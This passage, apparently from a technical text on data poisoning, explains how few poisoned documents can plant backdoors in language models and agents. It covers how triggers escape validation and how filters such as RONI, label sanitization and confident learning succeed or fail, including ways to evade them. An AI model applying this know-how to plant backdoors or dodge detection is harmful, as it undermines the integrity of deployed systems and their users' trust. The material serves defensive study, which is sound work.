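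The best predictor of how many mislabelled examples an attack needed was the difference in loss between two models. Rose and colleagues searched for a model that got at least half the group wrong but did as well as possible on the clean data overall, then compared its loss with the clean model's. If the difference was small, the attack needed few mislabelled examples, since the model could change its answer for the group without making many errors elsewhere. A validation score measures nearly the same thing as this loss, so the groups that can be attacked with the fewest examples tend to be those whose failure changes the overall score least.

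Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, ran 1,626 attacks on neural networks trained on census data, online comments and celebrity photographs. They relabelled existing examples in groups that shared certain attributes. When a group had two wrong labels for every correct one, the attacks did 89%, 45% and 22% more damage to the largest models than to the smallest on the three data sets.

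Group size affected the loss of accuracy, unlike in the linear models. Accuracy fell by an average of only 4 points for the smallest groups of comments and 9 points for the smallest groups of photographs. For one group of 314 comments, accuracy fell by 2 points in a tiny language model and by 82 in a medium-sized one. The larger model treated the comments as a group with its own label, as the theorem assumes, but the smaller one apparently did not.

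The 200 malicious programs with P are a small group, but their rarity may not protect them much because P is an explicit input to the detector. Gupta and colleagues found the most damage in the census data, where the model also receives the attributes that define each group as inputs. They suspect that this makes groups easier to single out.

The smallest possible target is a single input. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) slightly altered correctly labelled dog pictures so that a network would classify one chosen bird as a dog. It was the first clean-label attack shown to work on deep networks trained from scratch. They trained 72 networks at each of three poison levels, 0%, 0.5% and 5%. All three groups reached about 80% validation accuracy, and their curves were indistinguishable throughout training. The loss on the chosen bird, however, differed clearly between the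 groups. At 5% poison, nearly all the networks classified the bird as a dog, and at 0.5% some did.

These curves were an early demonstration that poison need not show up in validation, though a wrong prediction on one bird picture could lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. It is more surprising that altering 2,500 training images did no visible harm to the other predictions. Overall accuracy suffered only at 10% poison. Success also varied widely between target pictures. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) criticises average success rates for hiding this variation.

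### Testing by subgroup

A developer who suspects an attack on P can measure recall on only the malicious programs with P. In the clean validation set, this recall falls from 40 out of 40 to 0 out of 40, which sampling error could not explain. The test requires correct labels, enough cases, and a way to know which group to check.

The number of cases depends on how common the pattern is. If it occurs with frequency q, the chance that n random records all lack it is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

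n ≈ 3/q

Malicious programs with P make up 0.2% of all records, so a developer needs about 1,500 random records for a 95% chance of including at least one. A trusted set of 1,000 records would contain two on average and none 13.5% of the time.

One case is too few to estimate recall reliably. To establish with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 10% of malicious programs containing P, the developer would have to see it catch 29 in a row. A random sample would need about 14,500 records to include that many. If the developer already knows that P matters, it is much easier to collect 29 such programs and add them to the trusted set. The developer should keep the result separate from the overall score, because these programs would again have little weight there.

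An attack is harder to find when it targets a pattern that nobody thought to test. A detector with 1,000 yes-or-no features has about 500,000 pairs of features, and each pair defines a possible group. Testing them all will turn up some bad results by chance, but a complete failure still stands out. If a detector normally catches 90% of malware, the chance that it misses eight unrelated programs in a row is one in 100 million. However, real malware comes in families, and a detector that misses one member is likely to miss others, so an analyst would still have to work out which failures come from an attack.

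Developers can test only the groups they can identify. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that dividing validation data by recorded attributes misses failures linked to unrecorded image features. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures don't always match the categories developers have.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups. In one, experts list the important groups in advance and label the test data accordingly. This revealed the weakness on subtle hip fractures, but it takes a lot of work and misses any group the experts leave out. In another, a reviewer looks through the model's errors for something they have in common. A radiologist discovered the chest-drain problem this way, but a reviewer could easily overlook a group with only a few cases.

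The third method is to cluster the model's representations of the test examples and compare error rates between clusters. For collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 17% of the cases in a high-error cluster and 84% of those in a low-error one, suggesting that the model did worse on cases without drains. For abnormal bone X-rays, clustering barely separated the groups that the researchers already knew about. Clustering can find a group only if the network represents its members differently from other inputs. A detector that has learned to ignore P might no longer make that distinction.

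For malware, reviewing the errors seems the most promising of the three. The corrupted detector misses 40 malicious programs that all contain P, and counting the features in the malware it misses could reveal this. The count works only on correctly labelled data, because most malware containing P is labelled benign in the poisoned source.

### Triggers missing from validation data

Subgroup testing fails to detect a backdoor when the trigger never occurs in the validation data. The backdoored detector flags malicious programs with P unless they also contain R. If no validation record contains R, the detector has perfect recall on programs with P and can give the same verdict as a sound detector on every record.

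*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) treats inputs with a trigger as a subgroup that the attacker has created. Ordinary validation data contains no members of that subgroup, so validation scores may drop little or not at all.

A larger sample doesn't help if the trigger never occurs in the data being sampled. The formula 3/q gives 1,500 records for a pattern found in 0.2% of the data and three million for one found in a millionth of it, but no finite number for a frequency of zero. In Kaspersky's experiment, for example, the trigger was a date, which no genuine email collected before that day can carry. Benchmarks for language models also miss the poisoning if none of their questions contains the trigger.

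Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that a safety classifier missed up to 96% of harmful queries of one kind when 1% of its training data was poisoned.

A backdoor sometimes slightly lowers accuracy on clean data, as in the attack by Jha and colleagues that changed only labels. But a developer who notices the drop can't tell from the score that a backdoor caused it.

If the validation data comes from the poisoned source, it contains the trigger with the attacker's labels. Suppose 200 of the 20,200 validation records contain both P and R and are labelled "benign". The sound detector flags them all and the backdoored one passes them, so the backdoored detector scores 0.99 percentage points higher. Those records are also the developer's best chance of finding the trigger, because an analyst who examines them will see malicious programs that all contain R and are labelled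 benign.

Clean validation data doesn't contain the trigger, so the developer would have to add it deliberately. Someone who knows R can add it to malware that the detector catches and see whether the verdict changes. Someone who doesn't know R faces an enormous number of candidates. A four-byte string alone has 4.3 billion possible values, and a trigger can also be a date, a pair of glasses or a combination of ordinary features.

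## How much poisoned text a language model needs

A language model learns to continue text, so most of its training data has no labels like "benign" and "malicious". But at each stage of training, some part of the data acts as a label, and an attacker can make it wrong.

In pretraining, the longest stage of training, developers train the model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Each token is therefore the label for the text before it, so an attacker who writes a whole document controls both the text and its labels.

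In fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a response, and the response is the label. A mislabelled example might give a helpful answer to a harmful request that the developer wants the model to refuse. In preference data, an annotator compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. An attacker who reverses that choice flips a label, as does one who relabels malware as benign.

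### A fixed number of documents

In 2023 Alexander Wan and colleagues showed that about 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples could make T5, an early language model, treat a chosen phrase as negative. Most later studies gave the poisoned share instead of the number. Yiming Zhang and colleagues, for example, planted backdoors in 2024 by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. If attackers always needed 0.1%, large models would be fairly safe, because developers train them on so much text that most attackers couldn't supply 0.1% of it.

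Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power well. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice as much text. They trained each of these eight set-ups three times with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, which made 72 models in total.

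The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token and rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. Training on 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity after the trigger by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but 100 documents were too few for the attack to work.

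The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attacker had needed the same share for every model, the largest would have required more than 5,000 documents. Each model also learned the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents, and this pattern was clearest in the runs with 500 of them.

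Like marker R in the malware example, the trigger appears in no clean examples, so the poison has none to outweigh. This would explain why the amount of clean text mattered so little.

The figure of 250 is specific to this experiment. The experiment tested only three quantities of poisoned text, so the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250. The researchers also chose a simple behaviour, gibberish, because they could measure it during pretraining. In a second set of experiments, they resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Although the poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples.

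Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on the poison. When every example in a batch was poisoned, the attack worked well after four batches, or about 4,100 examples. Five such batches changed Pythia's scores on eight standard benchmarks by at most one percentage point.

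### Fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests if the prompt contained a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

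They then planted the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public fine-tuning service. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest.

The number does grow slightly with the size of the training set. The researchers fitted a curve to the GPT-3.5 results, of the form

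success rate = (2/n)^(bᵏ)

Here n is the size of the training set, k is the number of poisoned examples, and b is a constant a little below 1. Solving for k at a success rate of 80% gives

k = ln(ln(n/2) / 0.223) / ln(1/b)

By this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises k by about 17%. To discredit P, the attacker would need a hundred times as many. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit their data about as well, so the curve is a weak basis for predictions about much larger sets.

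The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned ones needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers reduced the learning rate by a factor of 16.

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a similar threshold of about 50 poisoned examples in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000, for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The poisoned responses contained nothing harmful, so a filter that looks for harmful text would have passed them. After training, up to about 80% of attacks using unsafe requests succeeded. On average the trigger made harmful answers about five times as likely, so the fine-tuned models also gave some without it. GPT-3.5 learned the compliant opening but mostly stopped after writing it.

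### What later training removes

Developers usually train a model further between pretraining and release, and a backdoor can fade during that training. In Pythia, the language-switching backdoor weakened slowly over at least 1,700 further steps on clean text. How quickly it weakened depended on how the researchers had spread the poison, though three cases were too few to establish a rule. In Llama, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero.

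Training against the specific behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues used German questions with English answers as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 of these examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5, and longer training brought it close to zero in Pythia. This test favours the defender because the examples directly contradict the backdoor. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples this way, and will contradict it only if ordinary safety training happens to cover the same behaviour.

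Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor meant to make an agent issue a command of the attacker's choice. Ordinary training did not contradict this backdoor. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, using only clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

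One trigger was text that occurs naturally on the target's computer. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent finds it. The finished agent had 32 tries at each prompt containing the trigger, and the table gives the share of those prompts on which it issued the command at least once.

| Parameters | Naturally occurring trigger | Inserted trigger |
|---|---|---|
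| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries works makes sense for an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but it produces high figures. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, 92.7% would mean that about 8% of single tries succeed, and 10.5% would mean that about 0.35% do.

The clean training barely affected the stronger backdoor. At 4 billion parameters, the natural trigger worked in 92.0% of tries after fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of training. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of tries. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for a clean one, so these scores did not reveal the attack.

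The poison came to 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents, much more than in the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with the inserted trigger, with one run at each level. In the run with the full amount, the agent issued the command on 20.0% of prompts, above the three-run average of 10.5%. With a tenth of the poison, the rate fell to 0.8%. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the backdoor was still detectable but unreliable, working on 1.4% of prompts. On a test of about 1,000 prompts, these two rates represent roughly 8 and 14 prompts, so the difference between them is probably chance.

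### Number or share

These experiments varied different things, so they answer different parts of the question.

| Experiment | Model size | Amount of data | Poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 600 million to 13 billion | Grew with the model | Same numbers at every size | 250 documents worked at every size |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Fixed | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | Number varied | 50 to 90 examples gave 80% success |
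| Tan and colleagues | 1 billion and 8 billion | 1,000 to 10,000 examples | Number varied | Effect levelled off at about 50 examples |
| Hu and colleagues, main runs | 0.6 to 4 billion | Fixed | Number and share fixed | Success rose with size |
| Hu and colleagues, lower doses | 4 billion | Fixed | Number and share fell together | Success fell from 20.0% to about 1% |

In the first experiment, extra clean text might have weakened the backdoor while extra parameters helped the model learn it from fewer examples, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The runs with half and twice the usual text varied the data fourfold without changing the model, and they suggest that extra clean text does not weaken a backdoor much. The fine-tuning results extend this evidence to a hundredfold range of data. For simple backdoors within the tested range, the number of poisoned examples is therefore a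 better measure than their share.

Hu and colleagues kept both the number and the share of poisoned examples the same across their main runs, so the runs reveal little about which matters more. They do isolate the effect of model size better. Larger models were more vulnerable to the same amount of poisoned text, though the smaller models trained on more text per parameter (about 167 tokens at 0.6 billion parameters and 25 at 4 billion), which may have contributed to the difference. Souly and colleagues cite work by Dillon Bowen and colleagues that also found larger models more susceptible to poisoning in fine-tuning.

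Nobody has run either pretraining experiment at the scale of the leading commercial models, which Hu and colleagues describe as orders of magnitude larger than theirs. Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents, an attacker might need only 250, or 0.000004% of the text. If the agent backdoor needs a constant 0.1%, the attacker would have to supply about six million documents of the same length. One person could produce 250 documents but probably not six million. Hu and colleagues' tests at lower doses don't show whether the number or the share matters, because both fell together.

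An attacker with good access may still be able to poison 0.1% of the training data. Carlini and colleagues' upper estimate is that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. According to Souly and colleagues, that would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining collection.

Both pretraining studies planted fixed, easily recognised outputs, so neither shows how much poisoned text it would take to make a coding agent write subtly insecure code suited to each project. Many developers add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that gives more weight to high-quality text, and nobody knows how this stage affects a backdoor.

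### When the share matters

The share is a better measure when the attacker wants to make a model worse in general, since the corrupted text then competes with all the clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage approximately followed a power law:

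Δ ≈ C εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The constants C and a changed with the size of the model and the length of training, and a was not a whole number.

The fractional exponent is unexpected. In a smooth model, a small poisoned share ε moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The loss on clean text has zero slope at its minimum, so a small move away from the minimum raises the loss only in proportion to the square of the distance. The damage should therefore be proportional to ε², and cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth should cut the damage to a ten-thousandth.

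Halder and colleagues show how a fractional exponent can arise when rare, extreme examples hold much of the useful information. A training method can guard against poison by limiting the influence of extreme examples, but it loses some of the information in the genuine ones. In their simplified regression model, the best compromise gives an exponent of q/(q + 2) when the number of features keeps pace with the amount of data, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. The constant q is lower when extreme examples are more common. With q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth reduces the damage about 16-fold in the first case and 460-fold in the second. Small amounts of poison then do more harm than the smooth theory predicts. The researchers treat the link between this model and real language models as a hypothesis.

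### Adding clean data

If a certain number of poisoned examples is enough to poison a model, adding clean data won't necessarily protect it. Clarke and colleagues found that their digit classifier learned a backdoor better after they added clean digits, and that clean data can also make poisoned examples more effective in language models.

Researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German, but text written by one copy of a model can pass on traits to another copy through faint statistical patterns, an effect called subliminal learning. A second copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. After training on the mixture,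 the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that included the name and to none that did not.

Adding more poisoned lists didn't make up for leaving out the clean ones. Training on poisoned lists alone, even twenty times as many, produced German in at most 4% of answers. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and was zero when all of them were. The clean lists helped the model associate German with the user's name rather than with the task of continuing numbers.

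The effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. When Clarke and colleagues used 600 examples with outdated bird names as the poison, Qwen3-8B answered general questions in a 19th-century style 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 requests with modern bird names increased this to 71.9%, again only for prompts with the trigger.

With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor. The kind of clean data also mattered, since replacing all the clean lists with general instructions brought the rate to zero. Adding more clean lists weakened the backdoor again once the poisoned share was so low that the average batch contained less than one poisoned example.

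These results come from fine-tuning two small models, nearly always by adjusting a small set of added parameters, so they may not apply to pretraining. They do show that training a model on only a suspicious batch of data is an unreliable test, because the batch may have no visible effect alone but create a backdoor when mixed with similar clean data.

### False medical text

False claims can do harm without a trigger. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack that put medical misinformation into a language model's training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that when false text made up 0.001% of the data, harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

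The increase is small compared with the success rates of the backdoors, although the measures differ. One likely reason is that accurate text on the same subject counteracts false medical claims, just as real malware that contains P counteracts the attacker's records. If so, an attacker should need more poison for a subject that more accurate text covers, and would find it easier to change a model's answers about an obscure drug than about a common one. The comparison with malware also helps explain the benchmark scores, since a general test contains few questions on any one medical claim. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review for clinicians, concludes that benchmark performance alone can't be the main safety signal, and recommends testing models for adversarial misinformation.

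### Flipped preferences

Preference data comes closest to the malware example because each pair of responses has a label that an attacker can reverse. A common way to train on it is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. For each pair, the loss is

ℓ = −ln p, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and z = β(G₁ − G₂)

G₁ is the logarithm of the preferred response's probability under the current model divided by its probability before this training. G₂ is the same quantity for the rejected response. The constant β controls how strongly the difference between G₁ and G₂ affects the loss.

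*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses the effect of flipping one label in a simplified, linear version of DPO. A correct pair pulls the parameters towards the preferred response with a strength proportional to 1 − p. After the flip, the pair pulls the other way, in proportion to p. The flip therefore always changes the pull by 1 in these units, whatever the model has learned so far. Relabelling a record with P has the same effect in logistic regression.

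The analysis also gives a minimum number of flips:

number of flips ≥ ‖g‖/(2β)

Here g is the total pull that the clean data would have on a model that already behaved exactly as the attacker wants, and ‖g‖ is its size. Because g is a sum over all pairs, doubling the data set with similar pairs roughly doubles both g and the number of flips required. The paper cites a related result by Andi Nika and colleagues, which shows that an attacker who adds new pairs also needs a number proportional to the size of the data set. These results are consistent with the near-constant number for backdoors, because this attacker, like the one who discredits P, has to outweigh clean examples.

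Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured how randomly flipped labels affect reward models, which score responses and can then guide a language model's training. Flipping 16.3% of the labels halved the gap between the scores of better and worse responses in a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion parameters needed 32.6% for the same effect. The usual test, which counts how often the model scores the preferred response higher, showed little of this effect, with accuracy falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were flipped.

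The effect also depended on which pairs were mislabelled. When Wu flipped 30% of the labels, the smaller model reversed 23% of its preferences if the flips fell on the pairs with the clearest difference in quality. It reversed 40% if they fell on the closest pairs, nearly as many as when half of all labels were flipped at random. Ahfock and McLachlan found the opposite, that errors on borderline cases can be harmless. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most of what a reward model learns.

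Annotators may not catch such errors. In Wu's experiment, 50 people chose between pairs of responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the chosen one, and participants failed to notice 91% of the time. So developers can't assume that asking annotators to justify their labels would expose tampering.

Estimates of how much preference data must be poisoned to plant a backdoor vary widely. *SAFER* (2025) cites an attack on DPO that needed 0.5% poisoned pairs and another that flipped only 0.3% of the labels, chosen carefully. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to produce a backdoor that worked regardless of the request. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), even 10% had a limited effect on what the models wrote.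 DPO rewards only the difference between two responses, so a model can satisfy it by making the rejected one less likely, without becoming likely to write the poisoned one. All these figures are shares, and the studies differ in their aims and models, so they don't show whether a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough for preference data too.

Because a flip has a constant effect, the defender can also calculate before training how much damage each pair could do if someone had reversed it. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes removing the K pairs with the largest possible effect, where K is the most flips the developer expects. The developer doesn't need to know which labels are wrong. Each remaining flip can do no more damage than the most influential pair left in the data. But if there was no attack, the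 method still discards the K potentially most informative pairs, which pulls the model away from what it would have learned from the full dataset.

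## Finding poisoned examples from their labels and losses

A developer who suspects poisoning can try to find the bad examples before training. The simplest methods use only the examples, their labels and the predictions of a model trained on them. Most score each example by how suspicious it is, and the developer then inspects, relabels or deletes the highest-scoring ones.

### Few true finds among the flags

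Poisoned examples are rare, so even an accurate filter can flag mostly clean ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 records are poisoned, a share of 0.1%. A filter that catches 90% of the poisoned records and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones will flag 90 poisoned records and 4,995 clean ones. Only 1.8% of the flagged records are poisoned, so an analyst would have to examine about 57 of them for each poisoned one. For half the flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag no more than 0.09% of the clean records. In the malware example, where the poisoned share is 0.99%, 85% of the flags would still be wrong if the filter wrongly flagged 5% of the clean records.

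The developer could instead delete everything the filter flags. Losing a random 5% of the clean data does little harm, and the filter doesn't have to catch all the poison. A detector whose only feature is P classifies records with P correctly again once the developer has deleted 811 of the attacker's 1,000 records. But a filter's mistakes are seldom random. The 200 correctly labelled malicious records with P are unusual, and after the attack their labels conflict with the labels of most similar records, so a filter may delete the records the detector needs.

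### Testing each example's effect

Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) measures how an example changes a model's accuracy. Nelson and colleagues designed it to protect SpamBayes from their own dictionary attack. To test an email, the developer draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from existing mail. The developer trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the email, then counts how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong. The developer averages the results over five such draws and rejects the email if it clearly increases errors. The training sets are small so that one email, at almost 5% of the data, has a measurable effect.

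The researchers tested 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary email, repeating the test 15 times for each variant. Every dictionary email caused the filter to misjudge, on average, at least 6.8 more of the about 25 legitimate messages in the validation set. No ordinary spam message caused more than 4.4 such errors, so a threshold separated the two groups perfectly.

RONI could not pick out the emails from the narrower attack, which aimed to block one expected message. That message had not yet arrived, so it wasn't in the validation set, and the attack emails did little harm to the filter's accuracy on the messages in that set. RONI therefore works best against attacks that do broad damage.

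The attack on P would also escape RONI. A random sample of 50 clean records includes a malicious program with P less than 10% of the time, so most tests could not detect the harm. In the poisoned data, 83% of the records with P are labelled benign, so if the developer draws the sample from there, the attacker's records would tend to improve the score. Testing each record against the full training set doesn't help either, because removing one of the attacker's 1,000 records raises the probability that a program with P is malicious from 16.53% to 16.54%, too little to change any verdict.

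The harm is easier to see in validation when wrong labels lower overall accuracy, though this also depends on the model. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels on handwritten digits lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 7 percentage points. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points.

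### Leaving out a whole source

Testing examples in groups makes their combined effect easier to measure. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, group records by origin, such as the account or device that supplied them. They train one model on all the untrusted data and another without one of the sources. If the second model does better on a trusted set, they permanently remove that source. They repeat this test for each source. This takes one comparison per source instead of at least one per record, but it requires a reliable log of where each record came from.

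A developer without a trusted set can divide each source's records between training and evaluation, and leave the suspected source out of both. The researchers used a small simulation with 200 honest points and 30 false ones to show why both exclusions matter. Removing the false points from the training data moved the model's boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the true value of 0. But measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the false points in the evaluation data now counted as errors. When the researchers removed those too, accuracy rose to 93%.

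The version with a trusted set was tested more thoroughly. In one experiment, two devices supplied 200 poisoned points out of 1,000 training points, which lowered a classifier's accuracy by about 20 points. The method needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence, and with 280 it came close to the accuracy of a model trained without the poison. A calibrated version of RONI did poorly even with larger trusted sets. The test was fairly easy, since each device sent either only poisoned data or only clean data. Even so, the method sometimes lowered accuracy. When a tenth of the devices sent poisoned data and each device supplied 50 points, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 83.4%, probably because the method discarded data from clean sources.

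If one account supplied all 1,000 false malware records, leaving out that account's records would restore the correct verdict on programs with P. However, the detector would make only 38 fewer errors on 20,000 clean validation records, and training runs of a neural network can differ by about that much by chance. The method also removes a source after any improvement, so it would discard many harmless sources by chance.

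An attacker could evade the test by using two accounts with 500 records each. Removing either account would still leave 500 false records, more than the 190 needed to cancel out the honest ones, so accuracy would not change. Comparing losses instead of accuracy might reveal the attack, because removing one account raises the probability of malice from 16.5% to 28%. Baracaldo and colleagues assume that sources act independently and leave collusion for future work.

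### Comparing labels with neighbours

A wrong label can stand out because similar examples have a different one. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) uses this to correct labels. For each training example, the method finds the k other examples most similar to it and their most common label. If the share of those k examples with that label is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, the method gives the example that label too. The developer can repeat the process until no more labels change.

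The researchers tested the method on tumour, handwritten-digit and spam data, with 100 training examples at a time. Their attack flipped 20% of the labels, choosing at each step the flip that most harmed a linear classifier. This multiplied the error by 2.8 on the tumour data, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on the spam. After relabelling, the error was about the same as on clean data for tumours and spam, and slightly higher for digits. Without an attack, relabelling slightly increased the error, probably because it changed some correct labels where the classes overlap. The researchers chose k using a trusted set of 100 clean validation examples, which was as large as the training set.

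The method works well against this attack because the most harmful flips tend to fall on examples deep inside their true class, where most neighbours have correct labels. In the malware example, the result depends on how many false records the attacker adds. The table gives the expected results if the nine nearest neighbours of any program with P are chosen at random from the other programs with P, and η is 0.5.

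| False records added | False labels corrected | Honest "malicious" labels changed to "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 of 50 | 7 of 200 |
| 1,000 | 9 of 1,000 | 198 of 200 |

The method undoes most of the attack when there are 50 false records, because genuine records surround them. When there are 1,000, the false records outnumber the genuine ones five to one, and the method makes things worse by relabelling nearly all the genuine ones.

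The features used to measure similarity also matter. If the developer compares many features, a malicious program with P may be closest to correctly labelled malware without P, and its false label would stand out again. An attacker can counter this by adding near-copies with the same false label. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, up to 100 similar files shared a false label, so they could serve as each other's neighbours.

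### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) compares each label with the prediction of a model that did not train on that example, since a model that did might have memorised the wrong label. To get these predictions, the developer splits the data into, say, four parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the other three.

The method sets a threshold for each class j:

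tⱼ = the average predicted probability of class j among the examples labelled j

If an example's predicted probability for class j is at least the threshold tⱼ, the method counts j as the example's probable true class. If several classes meet their thresholds, it picks the most probable one, and if none do, it leaves the example out. It then fills in a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the number of examples labelled i that probably belong to class j. The examples counted off the diagonal are suspected label errors. The method scales each row so that its sum matches the total number of examples with that label, then uses the scaled counts to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong. The developer can delete the suspected examples directly, or use the estimates to decide how many examples to delete from each class.

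For the poisoned malware data, a perfect matrix would look like this:

| | Truly benign | Truly malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled benign | 90,000 | 1,000 |
| Labelled malicious | 0 | 10,000 |

Confident learning could miss all 1,000 false labels. Suppose that, among files without P, the detector gives those labelled malicious an average 90% probability of being malicious, and those labelled benign an average 99% probability of being benign. Including the records that contain P lowers these averages, which the method uses as thresholds, to 88.5% and 98.8%. If P is a program's only informative feature, the detector gives the program a 16.5% probability of being malicious and an 83.5% probability of being benign. Both are below their thresholds, so the method leaves these programs out of the matrix.

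The method's guarantees depend on the assumption that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an example's true class. An attacker can easily violate this assumption. In the example, about 9% of malicious programs have a false label, but the rate is 83% among those with P and zero among the rest.

Confident learning does much better on random errors. Northcutt and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, mislabelling some classes more often than others. The default version of confident learning found 86% to 88% of the errors, and 67% to 70% of the examples it flagged were mislabelled. They also checked 500 images it flagged in the unaltered ImageNet dataset and found a problem with 58% of them, though some of these had more than one valid label.

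These success rates depend on errors being common. The method found 86% of the CIFAR-10 errors, and 67% of its flags were correct, so it also flagged about 11% of the correctly labelled images. If it still flagged 86% of the errors and 11% of the correct labels when only 0.1% of the examples were poisoned, less than 1% of the flagged examples would be poisoned.

### Filtering by loss

Scoring examples by their loss takes even less compute, because training already calculates the loss on each one. Mislabelled examples usually have a high loss if the model has learned the correct pattern from the rest of the data.

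Trim is a defence for models that predict numbers. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) describes how Trim fits a model to part of the data, keeps the examples with the smallest errors, and fits the model again, repeating until the selection stops changing. Paudice and colleagues point out that the developer must estimate the number of poisoned examples in advance.

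In the malware example, filtering by loss would delete the wrong records. After training on the poisoned data, the one-feature detector has a loss of 0.18 on the attacker's records and 1.80 on the 200 honestly labelled malicious ones. A detector trained before the attack would have losses of 3.04 on the attacker's records and 0.05 on the honestly labelled ones, so a developer can use an older model to find the false labels if it had already learned about P.

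### Anti-Backdoor Learning

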